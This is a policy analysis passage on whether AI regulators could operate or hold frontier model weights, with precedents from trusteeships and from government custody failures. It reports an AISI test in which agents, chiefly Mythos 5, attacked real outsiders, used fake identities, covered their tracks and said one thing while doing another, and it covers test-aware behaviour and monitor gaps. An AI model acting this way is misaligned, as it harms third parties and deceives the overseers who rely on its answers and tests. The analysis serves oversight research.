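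Rosneft Deutschland, a subsidiary of Russia's largest oil company, had about 12% of Germany's refining capacity. Banks, insurers and suppliers were becoming unwilling to deal with it, which threatened its refineries. One of them, at Schwedt, supplies much of the fuel for Berlin and the surrounding region. In September 2022 the ministry made the Bundesnetzagentur trustee of Rosneft Deutschland too. Rosneft challenged the order and lost in the Federal Administrative Court in March 2023. The government renewed the trusteeship every six months until at least March 2026, while Rosneft remained the owner.

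In both cases a minister made the decision and the regulator carried it out. A regulator's founding statute may therefore not cover everything the regulator could do to a company, since another law can let someone else appoint the regulator as custodian. The government had to justify the Rosneft trusteeship every six months, which is better than the open-ended arrangement for Fannie Mae, but the trusteeship still wasn't short.

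### When it makes sense for a regulator to operate something

These powers exist mainly because stopping the activity would hurt the people the regulator is meant to protect. A closed bank cannot pay its customers' wages, and a region without a refinery runs short of petrol. Someone also has to keep cooling a damaged reactor. The powers are practical because regulators can usually keep the existing staff, and engineers and accountants understand reactors, refineries and banks fairly well. An AI model would meet these conditions in some situations and fail them badly in others.

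Suppose hundreds of hospitals use one frontier model to read scans, and electricity companies use it to balance supply and demand. If a regulator halted the model overnight, patients could die or the power could fail. Officials would have a reason to keep it running for those customers, at least until they found a replacement.

The case is weaker than it looks, however, because there are several frontier models to switch between. A hospital would have to test a new model on its own scans before switching, but it could do so in advance. Regulators could require hospitals and power companies to keep a working fallback, as hospitals already keep backup generators. A halt order could also let the developer keep running the model for essential users for a few weeks. Either measure would be much less dangerous than giving officials the weights. A power to operate the model would be hard to avoid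 only if there were no adequate substitute and the developer could not or would not keep running it.

A developer that goes bankrupt is a more realistic example. Its model might be no more dangerous than before, and customers would need time to switch to another provider. A bridge company could keep the model available while an administrator looked for a buyer, much as the FDIC did with Silicon Valley Bank.

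Staffing would be harder than at a bank. The engineers who run the model for customers might stay if someone guaranteed their pay, but rivals could hire the best researchers within days. However, running a finished model takes far fewer people than training the next one. The law would also have to require cloud companies to keep supplying computing power, as suppliers had to do for Silicon Valley Bank's successor, and someone would have to pay them. The NRC's experience suggests that a takeover power without money is nearly useless. Congress could copy the FDIC by making developers pay into a fund. But there are only a few frontier developers, so the failure of one could cost more than the others had ever paid in.

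Unlike a shut-down reactor, which still needs cooling, a model that nobody is running can sit on a disk indefinitely without harming anyone. The dangers are a sale to a buyer who would misuse the model and theft, especially if the bankrupt company has stopped paying its security staff. A regulator could deal with the risk of theft without running the model, by taking custody of the weights or having someone else guard them.

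A milder provision of the Atomic Energy Act bars anyone from transferring a reactor licence without the NRC's written consent. The NRC's 1980 study concluded that this applies even when bankruptcy law causes the transfer. A similar rule for frontier models would let a regulator reject a dangerous buyer without holding the weights. Without such a rule, a bankruptcy judge might have little reason to prefer a careful buyer to a reckless one who offered more, because bankruptcy courts try to get as much money as possible for creditors.

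AI models fall furthest short of the condition that experts understand the asset. Accountants can value a bank's loans within a reasonable range, and NRC engineers know what a reactor should do when a pump fails. Developers can't reliably predict what a frontier model will do in a new situation, as OpenAI discovered when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If a regulator took over a model because it was behaving dangerously, the new managers would be running the same weights, and the model would behave the same way. In that case the regulator should stop the model, or have the developer return to an earlier version with a long record of safe use. Silicon Valley Bank's problem, by contrast, was its finances, and its deposits and loans were still useful.

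A sensible power for regulators to operate AI systems would therefore be quite narrow. It could apply when a developer had gone bankrupt or abandoned a model, if essential services depended on the model and had no substitute. It could let officials keep the model available to existing users but not retrain it or put it to new uses, and it could expire within months. Much of the appeal of these limits is that they would make the power less useful to a government that wanted to control AI for its own purposes.

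### What this means for the legal premise

There is no general rule against regulators operating what they regulate, so Tamgen's legal premise has to be settled statute by statute.

The wording of US nuclear and banking laws gives the premise some indirect support. Congress explicitly wrote the power to "operate" into each, and American courts now expect clear authorisation for a major new use of agency power. An agency that could only halt or restrict a model would probably lose in court if it claimed that this included the power to run one. But Habeck took control of Gazprom Germania under a general trade law before parliament had written anything more specific, and the company was in public ownership by the end of that year. A legislature that wants its AI regulator never to operate a model would do better to say so in the statute than to leave the matter to a court.

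## How safely governments have kept dangerous systems and materials

A regulator that took over a bankrupt developer's model would have to protect the weights from theft. If it also ran the model, it would have to stop the model from harming anyone. In July 2026 a British government body failed to contain a frontier model that it was only testing.

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release, but has no regulatory powers. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute does not approve or ban models.

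### The test at the UK institute

In late July, UK AISI set seven models the hacking challenge of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left the models connected to the internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests at the time. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

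In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

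The AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The unauthorised activity had been going on since 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, as nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the institute's thorough disclosure but asked why it was running such a test without better controls four days after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The institute says it had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

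No agent broke out of the institute's test environment, but the agents could already reach the internet through an open connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

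### What the replays found

The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from just before the attack. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so far, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

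After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 edits. With a further section containing an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An official who asked the model about its plans could therefore have received a reassuring answer just before an attack.

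Anthropic found a similar difference between models in its replays. When runs started from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model did so in more than 8%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in most runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

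Anthropic's newer models rarely or never went that far. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models realising they were being tested. The institute's researchers could not rule out the second explanation, since the newer models mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. If that is why they behaved better, an agency would be wrong to relax its security after a good test result.

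All this evidence comes from simulated cybersecurity challenges, so it is a weak guide to how the models would behave in other work. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But the institute's researchers note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. An agency that used the developer's monitoring tools might miss such behaviour too.

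UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute now requires a specific reason for granting internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough.

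### Anthrax and smallpox

American government laboratories have much longer experience of holding dangerous materials, and some of their failures were very basic. In June 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories on its campus, believing that the bacteria were dead. It had no approved written plan for the work, and nobody had shown that its method would kill anthrax spores. The CDC first estimated that about 75 staff might have been exposed to live bacteria, but none of them fell ill.

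A few weeks later, a government scientist found six vials of smallpox virus in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health. An international agreement allows only two laboratories to keep the virus, one at the CDC and one in Siberia. The vials dated from the 1950s, and two still contained live virus. Nobody was infected, but the government had been breaking the agreement for decades without knowing it. Model weights would be even easier to lose track of, because an engineer can make an extra copy in minutes and forget to delete it.

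The US Army had a larger failure at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which used radiation to kill anthrax spores and then shipped them to laboratories for research and for testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found that its supposedly dead sample could still grow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. When the Pentagon tested 33 of Dugway's remaining batches, 17 contained live spores. Again, nobody is known to have fallen ill.

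Both anthrax failures happened because staff relied on a safety check that was too weak. Once a sample had passed, everyone who received it took fewer precautions. People could similarly take fewer precautions with a frontier model that passed its alignment tests by detecting that it was being tested.

### EternalBlue

Of these cases, EternalBlue is the most similar to a theft of model weights, because it was a computer file that a thief could copy without removing the original. The NSA built it to break into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

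In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced it had stolen NSA hacking tools. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A month later the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue, before many organisations had installed the fix.

Others soon built it into two major attacks:

- WannaCry, in May 2017, locked more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanded ransoms. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and officials estimated that the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.
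- NotPetya, in June 2017, began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Around the time of their announcement, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge quantity of secret files over about two decades. He went to prison for nine years, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the group.

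The NSA is one of the most capable organisations in the world at computer security, so a lack of skill probably does not explain the theft. The agency used EternalBlue to spy, which gave it a reason to keep the tool that a pure safety regulator would not have. While it did so, it left the flaw open in all affected computers. The American AI Security Act would give the same agency access to powerful models before their release.

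### How well companies have done

Companies hold almost all frontier weights today, and they have had security failures too. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

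On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, insiders at AI companies pose a risk similar to the one Martin posed at the NSA. Neither case shows that a company has lost its weights, though a successful thief might leave no obvious sign.

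Developers' own tests have also gone wrong, sometimes with worse results than the British one. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth, from January, that the search missed. Kumari reports that a Meta model altered a real website's database after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access.

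Another way to compare custodians is by how long their mistakes went unnoticed.

| Failure | How long it went unnoticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's test, 2026 | About three days | Its own security team |
| CDC anthrax, 2014 | About a week | Its own staff |
| Anthropic's January 2026 test | About seven months | Its own staff |
| Army anthrax shipments | Up to 11 years | A private company |
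| Forgotten smallpox vials | About 60 years | A government scientist, by chance |
| EternalBlue theft | Unknown | Unknown, but the thieves made it public |

The government had both the quickest and the slowest detections, so the table gives little reason to prefer either kind of custodian. Digital systems have an advantage in detection because they can automatically record what a model did, although the records only help if someone reads them.

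In most situations, a regulator that took a copy of the weights would add a custodian rather than replace one, because the developer would still have its own copy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of them has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.04

If a regulator holds a second copy of the system and is as careful as the developer, the risk of theft roughly doubles. Custody would reduce the risk only if the regulator was much more secure than the developer and the developer gave up its copy, as might happen after a bankruptcy.

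### Staff, money and computing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and the UK institute's at almost six times as much, with more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

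A House bill would raise the American center's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center's leadership has also been unstable. The administration removed its new director in April after four days, his replacement resigned within months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in.

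Current figures for the EU's AI Office are harder to find. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but their work included promoting AI as well as supervising it.

None of the three bodies has published a full account of the computing power it controls. The UK institute has advertised priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The EU helps pay for several supercomputers, though other organisations run them. The American center might be able to borrow time on the Department of Energy's supercomputers.

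### Whether an oversight body could run a model alone

All three could probably run a frontier model without its developer if they had the weights. Running a model for a few users takes far less computing than training it. When the American center evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025, it downloaded the published weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. A secret model would be harder to run because the agency would also need the developer's software or have to write its own, though a small team of good engineers could write it. Serving millions of customers or training a successor would be far beyond any of these bodies at present.

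Tamgen's premise that regulators couldn't do anything with an AI system is therefore probably already false for a body that has the weights. These bodies can't run the best closed models mainly because developers don't give them the weights.

Governments depend on developers even for testing. Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation again. But he conceded that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access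 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Securing a model is much harder than running one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, described five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. They thought no developer could yet reach that level, and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies. None of the three oversight bodies has shown that it could reach it alone. The UK institute could ask for help from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose former chief AI officer became the institute's interim director in 2025. But such agencies can also fail to protect their most dangerous files, as the theft of EternalBlue showed.

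An agency that can run a model but can't protect it is a particularly bad custodian, because it creates a risk of official misuse as well as theft. The American center would also offer little independence from the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters say the arrangement could bring the center more influence and money, but it gives anyone who shares Aiyen's worry about official custodians a reason to keep the weights elsewhere.

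### What the record leaves out

These cases cannot show how often governments fail, because years without an escape are rarely reported. The two authorised smallpox laboratories have kept the virus for about four decades without causing a known infection. That is a considerable success, but the six forgotten vials got far more attention. There is no count of safe years, for governments or companies, to compare with the failures.

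Secrecy also distorts the comparison. The public learned about EternalBlue because the thieves published it, and an intelligence agency would probably not disclose a theft that the thieves kept secret. Companies also have reasons to conceal incidents. The UK institute published its report a week after discovering the incident, so it looks worse than an organisation that had the same accident and hid it.

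The institute reported how many runs went as intended, so we know that agents misbehaved in 10 out of 122, or about 8%. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for the custody of model weights. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must report every theft, loss and release, and the government publishes yearly totals. Britain plans to make organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If the final law also covered public bodies that test models, the reports would begin to show whether those bodies are safer custodians than the companies.
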